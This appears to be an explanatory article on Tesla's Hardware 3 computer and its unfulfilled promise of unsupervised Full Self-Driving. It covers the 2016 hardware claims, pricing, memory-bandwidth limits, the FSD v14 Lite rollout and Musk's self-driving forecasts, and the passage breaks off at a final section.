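# Tesla's Hardware 3 and the promise of unsupervised Full Self-Driving

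## What Tesla promised in 2016 and what Musk conceded in 2025

In October 2016 Tesla began telling buyers that every car it built had the hardware to drive itself. On 29 January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would have to replace the driving computer in Hardware 3 cars whose owners had bought Full Self-Driving. Tesla designed Hardware 3 itself and fitted it from early 2019 to early 2023.

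Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's paid driving software. Since 2016, Tesla has sold it as a package that would eventually drive the car without human help. Early customers paid for a capability that did not yet exist, which Tesla expected to deliver later through a wireless update. This arrangement works only if the car's hardware is good enough on the day of sale. Fortune (2016) pointed out that a wireless update costs Tesla close to nothing per car. A retrofit puts a new computer, and perhaps new cameras, in a car the customer already owns. It requires parts and a technician's time for every vehicle.

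### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Customers today have FSD (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver must still watch the road, step in when the software makes a mistake, and take responsibility for what the car does. Tesla writes on *AI Computer Installations*, a support page for owners, that its cars "require active driver supervision and are not fully autonomous today".

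Unsupervised FSD drives with nobody in the car watching the road. On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, Musk described it as "unsupervised, no one in the car" and promised a paid ride service of that kind in Austin by June (*TSLA Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, transcript). The next day, Mathews (2025) noted in *5 Tesla takeaways as shares ‘become completely divorced from the fundamentals’* that Tesla had yet to tell private owners when they could take their eyes off the road.

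Liability for a crash when there is no driver is less settled. Musk indicated in April 2019 that Tesla would be liable for accidents its cars caused while driving themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*. He was speaking at an investor event, and the remark is not a term in a sales contract.

The distinction matters for the hardware because a computer that occasionally gets a junction wrong can still be useful when a person at the wheel catches the mistake, but may be unfit to drive without that person. A car can therefore run FSD (Supervised) for years, and even get better at it, on a computer that will never be capable of unsupervised driving.

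### The announcement of October 2016

Tesla made its promise in a blog post on 19 October 2016, headlined "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduces the text. Tesla wrote that, as of that day, all vehicles from its factory would have the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver".

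The equipment consisted of eight cameras covering every direction, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar and a computer with more than 40 times the power of its predecessor. Tesla was already building the Model S and Model X with it, and said the Model 3, which had not yet gone into production, would have it too. Tesla gave no date for self-driving in the post. It warned that until it had calibrated the system over millions of miles, the new cars would lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control, which the older cars had.

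Musk went further at a press conference the same day. In its order in a class action by California buyers, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes him as saying that all cars leaving the factory had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". Level 5 is the top of the engineers' standard scale, where a car can drive itself anywhere without a driver. He specifically named the cameras and the computing power, the two components that Tesla later had to revisit.

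From the start, owners of older cars had no practical way to upgrade. Musk wrote on Twitter on 20 October 2016 that converting an existing car would cost more than buying a new one. Fortune reported the remark and explained that the new cars had eight cameras, while the old ones had one.

### What buyers paid

In its first years, FSD was available only to buyers who also bought Enhanced Autopilot, a driver-assistance package. Electrek reported in August 2018 that Enhanced Autopilot cost $5,000 and that FSD cost another $3,000 when ordered with the car. Thomas LoSavio, who represents the buyers in the California class action, paid those prices for the two packages on a Model S in early 2017.

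Tesla later rearranged the packages and raised the price, which Green Car Reports (2022) lists as $5,000 until May 2019, $10,000 in October 2020, $12,000 in January 2022 and $15,000 from 5 September 2022. The list price for buyers of new Hardware 3 cars thus tripled in under four years, while the software still needed a driver. In 2024 Tesla cut the price from $12,000 to $8,000, according to ABC News' *Tesla cuts the price of its "Full Self Driving" system*. Musk announced in January 2026 that the one-time sale would end after 14 February, leaving only a subscription. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) puts the subscription at $99 a month at the time.

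### The hardware generations and the first free replacement

Tesla has fitted four versions of the hardware since the announcement.

| Hardware | Fitted from | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | October 2016 | Computer on a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia, with eight cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar |
| 2.5 | By August 2017 | The same platform with some added computing and backup wiring |
| 3 | March 2019 (Models S and X), April 2019 (Model 3) | Tesla's own computer |
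| 4 | 2023 | A faster computer, and cameras with a wider view |

The promise dates from 2016 and Hardware 3 from 2019, and some accounts run the two together. What Musk vouched for in October 2016 was Hardware 2. The promise reached the buyers of Hardware 3 cars because Tesla went on repeating it: the District Court found that the statement about hardware stood on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 until August 2024, a stretch that takes in the whole production run of Hardware 3. (The judge was deciding whether buyers could sue as a group, and has not ruled that the statement was false. The order also puts the release of Hardware 3 in 2021, which is too late. Tesla (2019) announced on 3 April of that year that the computer was already in production.)

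Doubts about Hardware 2 surfaced early. An owner took the computer apart and found one main processor and one separate graphics chip, while Nvidia thought that self-driving on its platform would need two of each. Electrek's *Tesla has a new Autopilot ‘2.5’ hardware suite with more computing power* (2017) reported this and said that Tesla had quietly begun fitting an improved version. Musk had said in 2016 that the computer's mount under the glove box was easy to reach if Tesla ever needed to swap it. In 2017, Tesla said it still expected to reach full self-driving on Hardware 2 without changes, but if that failed, "which we think is highly unlikely", it would give customers the 2.5 computer for free.

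The unlikely case occurred within a year, and the 2.5 computer was not enough to meet it. By August 2018, less than two years after declaring the hardware complete, Tesla was planning to replace its central part with a third computer. Musk said that everyone who ordered FSD would get it free. Electrek described it as the computer that would enable the features in the package, including the car's ability to drive itself.

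Tesla's AI Computer Installations page still lists the terms for that replacement. People who bought FSD and have computer 2.0 or 2.5 can get computer 3.0 for free, and some early cars can get new cameras too. Monthly FSD subscribers may have to pay for the computer. Electrek's *Tesla changes ‘all cars have self-driving hardware’ wording as HW3 lawsuits loom* (2025) reports that Tesla charged them $1,000, and objects that these owners had been told they had already bought the necessary hardware.

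The objection seems right on the wording. Tesla's 2016 claim covered all the vehicles in its factory, whether or not the buyer bought the software, but the remedy went only to those who had paid for the software up front. This limit has a practical basis, since a car that never runs FSD doesn't need the faster computer. But that reasoning doesn't cover an owner who decides to subscribe later or wants to sell the car to someone who might.

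### What Tesla claimed for Hardware 3

Tesla presented the new computer at its Autonomy Day, an event for investors on 22 April 2019. Musk repeated the earlier hardware claim almost unchanged, saying that all cars in production had "all the hardware necessary, compute and otherwise, for full self-driving" (ECN, 2019). According to an unsigned report on the blog Back to Back Latest News (2019), he also said that all Tesla needed to do was improve the software. The blog is a weak source by itself, but Tesla had made the same claim in its release of 3 April, writing that the computer "will enable full-self driving via future over-the-air software updates".

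Tesla had real engineering behind the claim. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Hardware 3 could perform 144 trillion operations a second, and that in Tesla's own benchmark it processed 2,300 camera frames a second, while Hardware 2.5 processed 110. It contained two complete computers, each with its own memory and power supply. Each worked out a driving plan, and the car acted if the two plans agreed. Musk said that any part could fail and the car would keep driving.

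These figures showed that the computer was about twenty times faster than the last one, but not that it was sufficient for unsupervised driving. Nobody at Tesla had yet written software that could drive without supervision, so nobody could know how large that software would be. The specifications included the speed of the chip's memory, which Musk later blamed as the limit. Tesla was also already working on a successor. According to the Back to Back Latest News report, Musk said the next chip was about half designed.

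### From a conditional offer to a concession

For five years Tesla maintained that Hardware 3 would be enough for full self-driving. It began to back away from that position in 2024. According to the District Court, Tesla removed the hardware statement from its Autopilot page that August. Its later wording has been looser. In October 2025 it told shareholders that every car it now delivered was "designed for autonomy", which Electrek read as a retreat that might help Tesla argue against free upgrades for recent buyers. Electrek's reading is speculation about motive, and a statement about cars delivered in late 2025 can hardly change what Tesla told buyers in 2020.

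Tesla executives expressed different levels of confidence in Hardware 3 in October 2024. At We, Robot, where the company presented its plans for driverless taxis, the vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, reportedly said that Hardware 3 cars would be capable of such service, which implies unsupervised driving. Musk was less sure on the earnings call later that month. He said that if Hardware 3 proved unable to drive safely without supervision, Tesla would upgrade the computer for free for those who had bought FSD. In Not Tesla App's *Discuss*, a forum thread among owners, one member compared the two statements and reported being confused. Musk's offer resembled the one from 2017, in that Tesla expected the hardware to suffice but would pay for an upgrade if it did not.

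Three months later, Musk dropped the condition. On the call of 29 January 2025, Travis Axelrod, Tesla's head of investor relations, read out a question from shareholders about whether Tesla expected to have to upgrade Hardware 3 vehicles and, if so, on what timeline and with what effect on capital spending. Musk said, "They're really asking the tough questions, aren't they?", according to the transcript published by Fortune (2025).

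Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, answered first, and he answered about software. Tesla was still making releases for Hardware 3. It had recently issued version 12.6, which he called "a baby V13" after the version then running on Hardware 4, and it was a significant improvement on what those owners had before. "So we don't give up on Hardware 3," he said, though its releases would trail those for the newer computer. (His opening words are a puzzle. In both transcripts he says that Tesla has not "started" working on Hardware 3, which clashes with the next sentence. He may have meant the retrofit, or he may have said "stopped".)

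After Axelrod thanked him, Musk added that the honest answer was that "we're going to have to upgrade people's Hardware 3 computer" for those who had bought FSD. It would be "painful and difficult", he said, "but we'll get it done". He then said he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

Musk and Taneja did not really contradict each other, because Taneja was talking about the supervised software, which Tesla could go on improving, and had not answered the question about an upgrade. Musk's answer is harder to reconcile with his own opening remarks on the same call, when he said that existing cars would become several times more useful once they were autonomous, "with no incremental cost change, just a software update". That answer, given later to shareholders, meant that his claim did not hold for the Hardware 3 cars in the fleet.

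Musk committed Tesla to a new computer only for owners who had bought FSD. He offered nothing to those who subscribed by the month or had never bought the package, although the 2016 statement had covered every car Tesla made. He did not say in that answer that the computer would be free, as he had in October, but his relief at the small number of buyers implies that Tesla would pay. He also did not say which computer it would be or mention the cameras, whose shortcomings he acknowledged only in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported. Shareholders had asked for a timeline and a cost, and he gave neither. Earlier in the call, Taneja had told them to expect capital spending in 2025 to stay level with 2024, without mentioning a retrofit.

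## Why the Hardware 3 computer falls short

In his January 2025 answer, Musk did not explain what was wrong with the computer. In April 2026 he said Hardware 3 falls short because it has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). In December 2026 he added that a flaw in the Hardware 3 chip had caused much of the gap in bandwidth.

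### From camera image to driving command

Tesla's engineers presented the computer at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, in August 2019. In the slides by Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, the driving computer receives data from the cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning, maps, wheels and steering, and sends commands to the units that move the car.

Neural networks do much of the processing between the camera images and the driving commands. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights, which are numbers learned in training, and adds up the results. A large network has far too many weights to fit on the processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips. For each new frame, the processor fetches the first layer's weights, does the arithmetic, and keeps the result for the next layer. It repeats this for each layer until the last one produces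 a driving command.

Camera images make up a small part of the memory traffic. Eight 1.2-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second produce about 350 million pixels a second. At two bytes a pixel, that is 0.7 GB/s, which even slow memory can handle. Most of the traffic comes from the neural network's weights, which the processor has to read again for every frame.

A data centre can fetch the weights once and apply them to many users' requests together. A car can't wait for a batch of frames to build up, because it may need to brake immediately. Tesla designed the chip to work efficiently on one input at a time for safety reasons, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*.

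### The chip and its successor

According to the chip reference site WikiChip, each Hardware 3 chip has twelve general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor and two neural processors that do the network's arithmetic. Each chip can perform 72 trillion operations a second, half of the computer's total of 144 trillion. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) explains that the second chip is there to check the first, not to add speed. The relevant figures here are therefore those for a single chip.

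WikiChip also lists a memory connection that is 128 bits (16 bytes) wide and makes up to 4,266 million transfers a second. Its maximum bandwidth is therefore about 68 GB/s.

Tesla could have given Hardware 3 more memory bandwidth. The Perspectives blog post *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC* gives two ways to supply a chip like this with data. One is high-bandwidth memory, which it describes as in many ways the right long-term answer but too expensive at the time. The other is cheap, conventional memory (LPDDR4), with a small store of very fast memory on the chip so that the processor uses the slower memory less often. Tesla chose LPDDR4 and 32 megabytes (MB) of on-chip memory. The choice fits the goals in Bannon and colleagues' slides: parts cheap enough to install two of everything, power use below 100 watts, and a computer that would fit into existing Hardware 2 cars.

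The design made sense for the networks of 2019. Tesla's speaker at Hot Chips 31 said the company needed custom hardware to run convolutional networks very fast (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*). A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across the whole image, so the processor uses each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. It therefore needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory.

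The public argument between Tesla and Nvidia in 2019 was also about arithmetic, and neither company's headline number measured memory. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, Nvidia objected that Tesla had compared its two-chip computer with a single Nvidia chip meant for driver assistance, and said the fair comparison was with an Nvidia system that performs 320 trillion operations a second.

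Hardware 4 has a memory bandwidth of 224 GB/s, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), and cameras of about 5 megapixels. Four times the pixels means roughly twice as many across the image and twice as many down. With the same angle of view, a pedestrian would cover as many pixels at 100 metres as at 50 metres with the old cameras. (Hardware 4's cameras have a wider view, which uses up some of that gain.)

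### How memory becomes the limit

A network can run at most as many times a second as the memory bandwidth divided by the data it must read per run. If it reads 2 GB of weights for every frame, a 68 GB/s memory limits it to 34 frames a second, however fast the processor is. The table applies this limit to three bandwidths, using 36 frames a second as an illustration. The bandwidth in the first row is Hardware 4's 224 GB/s multiplied by Musk's ratio of one eighth.

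| Memory bandwidth | Most data the chip can read per frame, at 36 frames a second | Most runs a second for a 2 GB network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 GB/s (Hardware 3, by Musk's ratio) | 0.8 GB | 14 |
| 68 GB/s (Hardware 3, as specified) | 1.9 GB | 34 |
| 224 GB/s (Hardware 4) | 6.2 GB | 112 |

If each weight takes up one byte, Hardware 3 can use about 800 million weights per frame in the first case, and Hardware 4 can use about 6 billion.

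Computing power is a much looser limit than memory bandwidth. At 36 frames a second, one Hardware 3 chip can do 2 trillion operations per frame. Using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so using 800 million weights once each takes 1.6 billion operations, less than a thousandth of what the chip can do. The processor would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. At 68 GB/s, a network must perform about 1,000 operations per byte it reads to keep the processor busy, and at 28 GB/s about 2,600. A convolutional network can do this because it uses each weight many times.

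On-chip memory eases the limit because the processor doesn't have to fetch weights that are already there. A network of 20 or 30 MB could stay almost entirely on the chip. But 32 MB of on-chip memory has room for at most 4 percent of a 0.8 GB network, and it must also hold intermediate results.

Large transformers tighten this limit. A transformer is the type of network behind chatbots. An autoregressive one produces its output in pieces and feeds each piece back in before computing the next, so every piece requires another run through the weights. If a driving network produced ten pieces per frame this way, Hardware 3's allowance of 0.8 GB would shrink to 0.08 GB. Tesla does not publish the size of its networks or how many of these steps they take, so this arithmetic illustrates how the limit works but not exactly where FSD reaches it.

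### Musk's explanations in April and December 2026

On the earnings call of 22 April 2026, a shareholder asked how Hardware 3 cars would reach Unsupervised FSD. Musk replied that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability", according to *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026). He said Tesla "did think at one point it would have that", but the computer had only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, and "memory bandwidth is the choke point" for an autoregressive transformer. He said an upgrade would require new cameras as well as a new computer.

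Musk's ratio did not match the specifications, which gave Hardware 3 a memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s, nearly a third of Hardware 4's 224 GB/s. In June, he gave a slightly different number, writing that Hardware 3 had about 15 percent of Hardware 4's "effective memory bandwidth", according to EVwire. That would be about 34 GB/s, half the specified bandwidth.

Musk explained Hardware 3's low bandwidth at the shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026, after an owner asked about it. He said Tesla had designed Hardware 3 to have a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth, but it ended up with about an eighth because of third-party circuitry in the chip's network controller. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), reports that he likened the problem to a hardware defect and did not name the supplier. Chip designers often license ready-made blocks of circuitry from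 other firms. "Network controller" here probably means the part that carries data between the memory and the processors inside the chip, since a fault there could limit the flow of data even when the memory itself works at full speed.

The arithmetic is consistent with this account. One eighth of Hardware 4's 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, which IT之家 and WinFuture both give as Hardware 3's real bandwidth. That is about 40 percent of the specified 68 GB/s. But the 28 GB/s figure is calculated from Musk's rounded ratio, and nobody has published a measurement. The calculation also assumes that Hardware 4 achieves its full bandwidth in use, which memory systems rarely do. If Musk was comparing the two computers' bandwidth in practice, Hardware 3's true figure is below 28 GB/s. Schock (2026) wrote in *Tesla HW3*, three days after the meeting, that the bandwidth numbers had no independent source.

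Some reports instead give 48 and 384 GB/s for the two computers, but the origin of these figures is unclear. Since 48 is exactly an eighth of 384, someone may have calculated the lower figure from the higher one using Musk's ratio. The 68 GB/s figure for Hardware 3 is better supported because it follows from the width and speed of the memory connection.

### Whether the flaw accounts for the failure

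The flaw would explain why Hardware 3 has an eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth when Tesla intended a third. With the intended 68 GB/s instead of 28 GB/s, Tesla could have run a network about 2.4 times as large, and owners would probably have had better supervised software. But the evidence suggests that even 68 GB/s would not have been enough for unsupervised driving.

The cameras are one reason to doubt that the chip flaw alone explains Hardware 3's shortcomings. Musk said in April that they would have to be replaced too, and a fault in the chip doesn't affect camera sharpness. Another reason is that customers' cars with Hardware 4 still need a driver who supervises, according to WinFuture, even though Hardware 4 has more than three times the bandwidth Tesla planned for Hardware 3. Tesla says Hardware 4 is sufficient, but Electrek (2026) counted three revisions of that computer in roughly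 two years and noted that Tesla had once made the same claim for Hardware 3. WinFuture also reports that Musk put the Hardware 3 board at about 4 percent of the performance of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. If he meant computing speed, he was describing a lack of processing power, separate from the bandwidth shortage, that the flaw did not cause.

Hardware 3's memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s seems unlikely to be enough for unsupervised driving. Nobody outside Tesla can know until the company has a network that drives customers' cars unsupervised and discloses how much data that network reads per frame.

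The December explanation also changes the kind of mistake Tesla made. Until then, IT之家 notes, the company had attributed Hardware 3's shortcomings to self-driving needing more computing power than it had expected. That is a bad forecast about software nobody had written yet. A chip that moves data at 40 percent of its specified speed was deficient on the day Tesla installed it, and Tesla installed it in about four million cars. (Production with Hardware 3 ended in 2023 at most factories, but WinFuture reports that Tesla's German plant went on until spring 2024.)

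Musk did not tell the meeting when Tesla had found out. His own statements indicate that Tesla knew about the low bandwidth by April 2026, since the one-eighth figure could not be derived from the specifications. The word "effective" in June also suggests this. An earlier date is plausible. In August 2024, Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, had said version 12.5 needed a smaller model on Hardware 3. His team had also written code to imitate operations that Hardware 4 performs directly. Tesla was therefore already working around the older chip's limits, though the imitated operations concern what the processor can compute, not how fast it reads data.

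By then, Tesla had been writing software for its own chip for more than five years. Engineers who tune networks for a particular processor routinely measure how quickly data arrives, and a shortfall of more than half would be hard to miss. But Tesla's engineers may have noticed the slow memory long before they traced it to a supplier's circuit, which would be consistent with Musk's account.

Musk's account has received little outside scrutiny so far. *Chipfehler* (Schilling, 2026), a report on the German site Hardwareluxx, calls the flaw Musk's "supposed" reason in its headline. No supplier has been named, so no other company can confirm or dispute the account, which rests on Musk's word.

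### FSD v14 Lite

For supervised driving, Tesla worked within the limit by using a smaller network. Hardware 3 cars had been stuck on version 12.6 since early 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* (2026). On 29 June 2026, Elluswamy announced that a first group of drivers was getting FSD v14 Lite, and Tesla released it widely on 21 July.

Tesla made v14 Lite by distillation, which means training a small network to copy a large one. Engineers first train the large network, the "teacher", without limiting it to what the small computer can run. They then show both networks the same driving situations and adjust the small network, the "student", until its outputs come close to the teacher's. The student needs fewer weights because it only has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so the computer has less to read for each frame. The teacher for v14 Lite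 was the version 14 software for Hardware 4. The student's input pictures were also blurrier, and Elluswamy wrote that the build fits the driving behaviour to both the cameras and the computer of Hardware 3.

On the April call, Elluswamy promised that v14 Lite would start a drive from park and "basically have all the features" of version 14 on Hardware 4. At the release, he said it offered a choice of where to stop at the destination, speed profiles on city roads and "significantly improved safety", but he gave no figures for the safety improvement in the announcement.

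The new version, v14 Lite, mainly lacks capacity. A small student model tends to copy its teacher well in common situations but less well in rare ones, because it has fewer weights to spare for them. The driver has to catch those mistakes, since v14 Lite remains a supervised system. The update also doesn't keep Hardware 3 level with newer cars for long. WinFuture reports that Hardware 4 cars had version 15 by December, and that Musk would neither promise it for Hardware 3 nor rule it out.

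Within two weeks of the wide release, owners were reporting overheating alerts from the driving computer and, in some cases, outright failures, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). Four owners had contacted Electrek directly. In *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, Stumpf reported on 5 August that some drivers had been locked out of FSD.

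Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, reports that the cars logged a thermal fault above 90°C and that some computers reached 96°C. In several cases the car displayed its red take-over warning and forced the driver to resume control. A few computers shut down completely and needed replacing. Drivers also complained of hesitation, stuttering brakes and braking for no visible reason.

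The OECD incident entry *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026) attributes the problems, in an AI-written summary, to software too demanding for the computer. The timing makes that plausible, and a network that keeps a chip busier will heat it more. But the reports come from a small number of owners among about four million cars, they were made in midsummer, and there is no failure rate from before the update to compare them with. Some Hardware 3 computers had also overheated before v14 Lite existed, including one in a 2023 Model 3 that, according to Torque News, regularly reached 99°C and shut down during FSD drives.

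Tesla then released version 14.1 Lite, partly to deal with the heat. On 21 August, an owner running that version posted a video of his car on a wet, foggy country road. The car drove at 32 miles an hour over a log lying across the lane, without braking or swerving. The video doesn't show whether the cameras failed to pick out the log or the network failed to react to it.

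## Musk's forecasts and what Tesla deployed

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since 2015, and how far he missed them depends on what he promised. Tesla has kept improving FSD (Supervised), and in January 2026 it began giving some taxi rides in Austin with no employee in the car. It has not yet let customers' own cars drive unsupervised, which is what FSD buyers paid for.

### Ten forecasts since 2015

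The last forecast in this table comes from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. The others are Musk's.

| When and where | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, interview with Fortune | Cars capable of complete autonomy | In about two years | Tesla's cars still needed a driver |
| October 2016, press conference | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
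| April 2019, Autonomy Day | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had no ride service until June 2025 |
| January 2025, earnings call | Paid rides in Austin with no one in the car | June 2025 | Rides began that month with a Tesla employee in the car |
| July 2025, earnings call | Ride service for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Service in two metropolitan areas |
| July 2025, earnings call | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, in some areas | End of 2025 | Tesla did not release it |
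| October 2025, earnings call | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and service in eight to ten metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | First rides without an employee in January 2026; still two areas at year's end |
| April 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | "Probably" the fourth quarter of 2026 | In October, Tesla moved the date to 2027 |
| April 2026, earnings call | Driverless rides in "a dozen or so states" (a hope) | End of 2026 | Two states by 3 December |
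| October 2026, earnings call | Customers' own cars drive unsupervised in Tesla's ride service | About the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Most of the million robotaxis Musk forecast in 2019 were to be cars that customers already owned. Owners would add them to a Tesla ride network, so Tesla only had to finish the software and send it out. The plan relied on Hardware 3. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, wrote that Musk had predicted "a future that never came". When Tesla did open a ride service, it used its own cars.

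Musk's July 2025 forecast that the service would reach half the U.S. population depended on regulators' approval, and he cut it back within three months. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* quotes the October version, "about eight to 10 metro areas". At the end of the year, the service ran in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which together have about ten million people. Even full coverage of both areas would have reached 3 percent of the U.S. population.

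Musk's forecasts about supervised software have been more accurate. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said he expected Europe and China to approve FSD in February (刘, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, 2026). The Netherlands approved it in April, according to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and by October it was available in nine EU countries. China had not approved it by 3 December, when Musk said he hoped for a decision that month. In April, he had said that he hoped to release version 15 of the software before the end of 2026 and was sure it would be out by early 2027. The first customers got it in November.

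### How fast the date receded

The forecasts for customers' cars allow a simple measure of slippage, since Tesla gave three dates for the same thing in 15 months.

| Forecast made | Target | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | End of 2025 | 5 months |
| April 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 5 to 8 months |
| October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | 5 to 8 months |

In the 15 months between the first forecast, in July 2025, and the last, in October 2026, Tesla's target date moved back by 15 to 18 months. Owners still waiting were therefore no closer to the target date than they had been in July 2025.

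Over the whole period, the record is slightly better. In December 2015, Musk predicted complete autonomy in about 24 months. Almost 11 years later, the target is five to eight months away, so the target date has slipped by a little less than the time that has passed. This comparison depends heavily on the two forecasts chosen, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

The promise has also become narrower. In October, Elluswamy gave the timing as "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). He described owners adding their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages, which means a car would drive unsupervised only where the ride service already operates. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts this with what Musk had sold since 2016, a car that takes its owner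 anywhere. Tesla was aiming to take in the first customers' Model Ys, but details of earnings and insurance were missing (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*). Tesla could therefore meet its 2027 date and still leave most FSD buyers without the product they expected.

### The Robotaxi service

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Ys. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, but a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and could stop the car. The service was less than Musk had promised in January, but it was a significant change from FSD (Supervised).

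By October 2025 the Austin cars had driven 250,000 miles with the driver's seat empty, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. The Bay Area service kept an employee at the wheel. Austin rides without a monitor on board began in January 2026, at first in a few cars, while others still carried one.

In April 2026, Tesla listed four areas of operation. It was expanding unsupervised rides in Austin and had just launched them in Dallas and Houston. The Bay Area still had safety drivers, which Lambert attributes to Tesla's reluctance to give California's regulator the data it requires from companies that go beyond driver assistance. Tesla was also preparing to open in Phoenix, Las Vegas and three cities in Florida.

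The service opened in Orlando and Tampa in July. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla began giving rides in Austin on 3 September in the Cybercab, its two-seat car without a steering wheel. By the end of that month, the service had driven almost 2 million driverless miles in total, after roughly eightfold growth in one quarter.

At its shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla said the total was 10 million miles and the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). About 8 million of those miles came in the last nine weeks, or nearly 900,000 a week.

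Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 and was giving over half a million rides a week in November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Tesla's total driverless mileage in December was less than 4 percent of Waymo's in June.

Tesla says that over its 10 million miles the service caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. This is encouraging, but Tesla compiled the record itself and chose where the cars drive. Lambert wrote in October that most service areas covered small parts of their cities and that the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. Ten million miles is also too few to judge the risk of deaths with much confidence. US traffic has about one death per 80 million miles, so ordinary human drivers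 would probably drive 10 million miles without one.

### FSD v15 and the first Cybercab sales

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to customers in North America on 21 November 2026. The main change is a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of the road. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and uses it in customers' cars, the Robotaxi service and its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla says the new encoder reduces by a factor of 25 the rate of critical interventions, in which a person has to take over to prevent danger. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Tesla published neither the underlying rate nor the data.

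Electrek's estimate, which Faisal cites, is that a 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would then need to make one about every four years. For a supervised system that would be very good. Without a driver it might not be enough. US police record roughly one crash for every half a million miles driven, so if even one in ten of those interventions prevented a crash, the unsupervised car would only match that rate. (An attentive driver can also become less attentive when the software needs help once in four years, which makes the supervised version harder to supervise.)

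Version 15 still requires a driver in customers' cars. Musk says the same version runs in the Robotaxis, but Tesla's release notes don't mention autonomous driving, according to *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026). Tesla chooses the streets and hours for its Robotaxis and can withdraw a car that has trouble, while a customer may set off for any address in any weather.

No customer's own car was driving unsupervised by the meeting of 3 December. The first to do so may be a Cybercab. On the October earnings call, Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year". In November, Tesla invited some people to buy one for personal use at $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software. Deliveries had not begun by the December meeting, but Musk planned to sell a small number of Cybercabs that month.

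Buyers will be able to use the car only inside the areas Tesla has marked out for driverless operation. Before the invitations went out, Dow (2026) asked in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* what a private owner would do with a car that nobody can steer if its software isn't ready. The restriction answers part of that objection for a buyer who lives and works inside a zone, but the car can't leave the zone, and it has no steering wheel for a person to drive it out.

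It's also unclear when ordinary buyers can get a Cybercab. 凤凰网科技 reports both the December deliveries to invited buyers and a plan to start delivering to individual customers in 2028. Perhaps the December deliveries are a small trial and general sales start in 2028. Federal approval is also unresolved. The US road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards, with replies due by 30 October.

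### Musk's defence and the critics' case

On the January 2025 call, Musk acknowledged that people had called him the boy who cried wolf, but said that "there's a damn wolf this time" and that it was a self-driving one.

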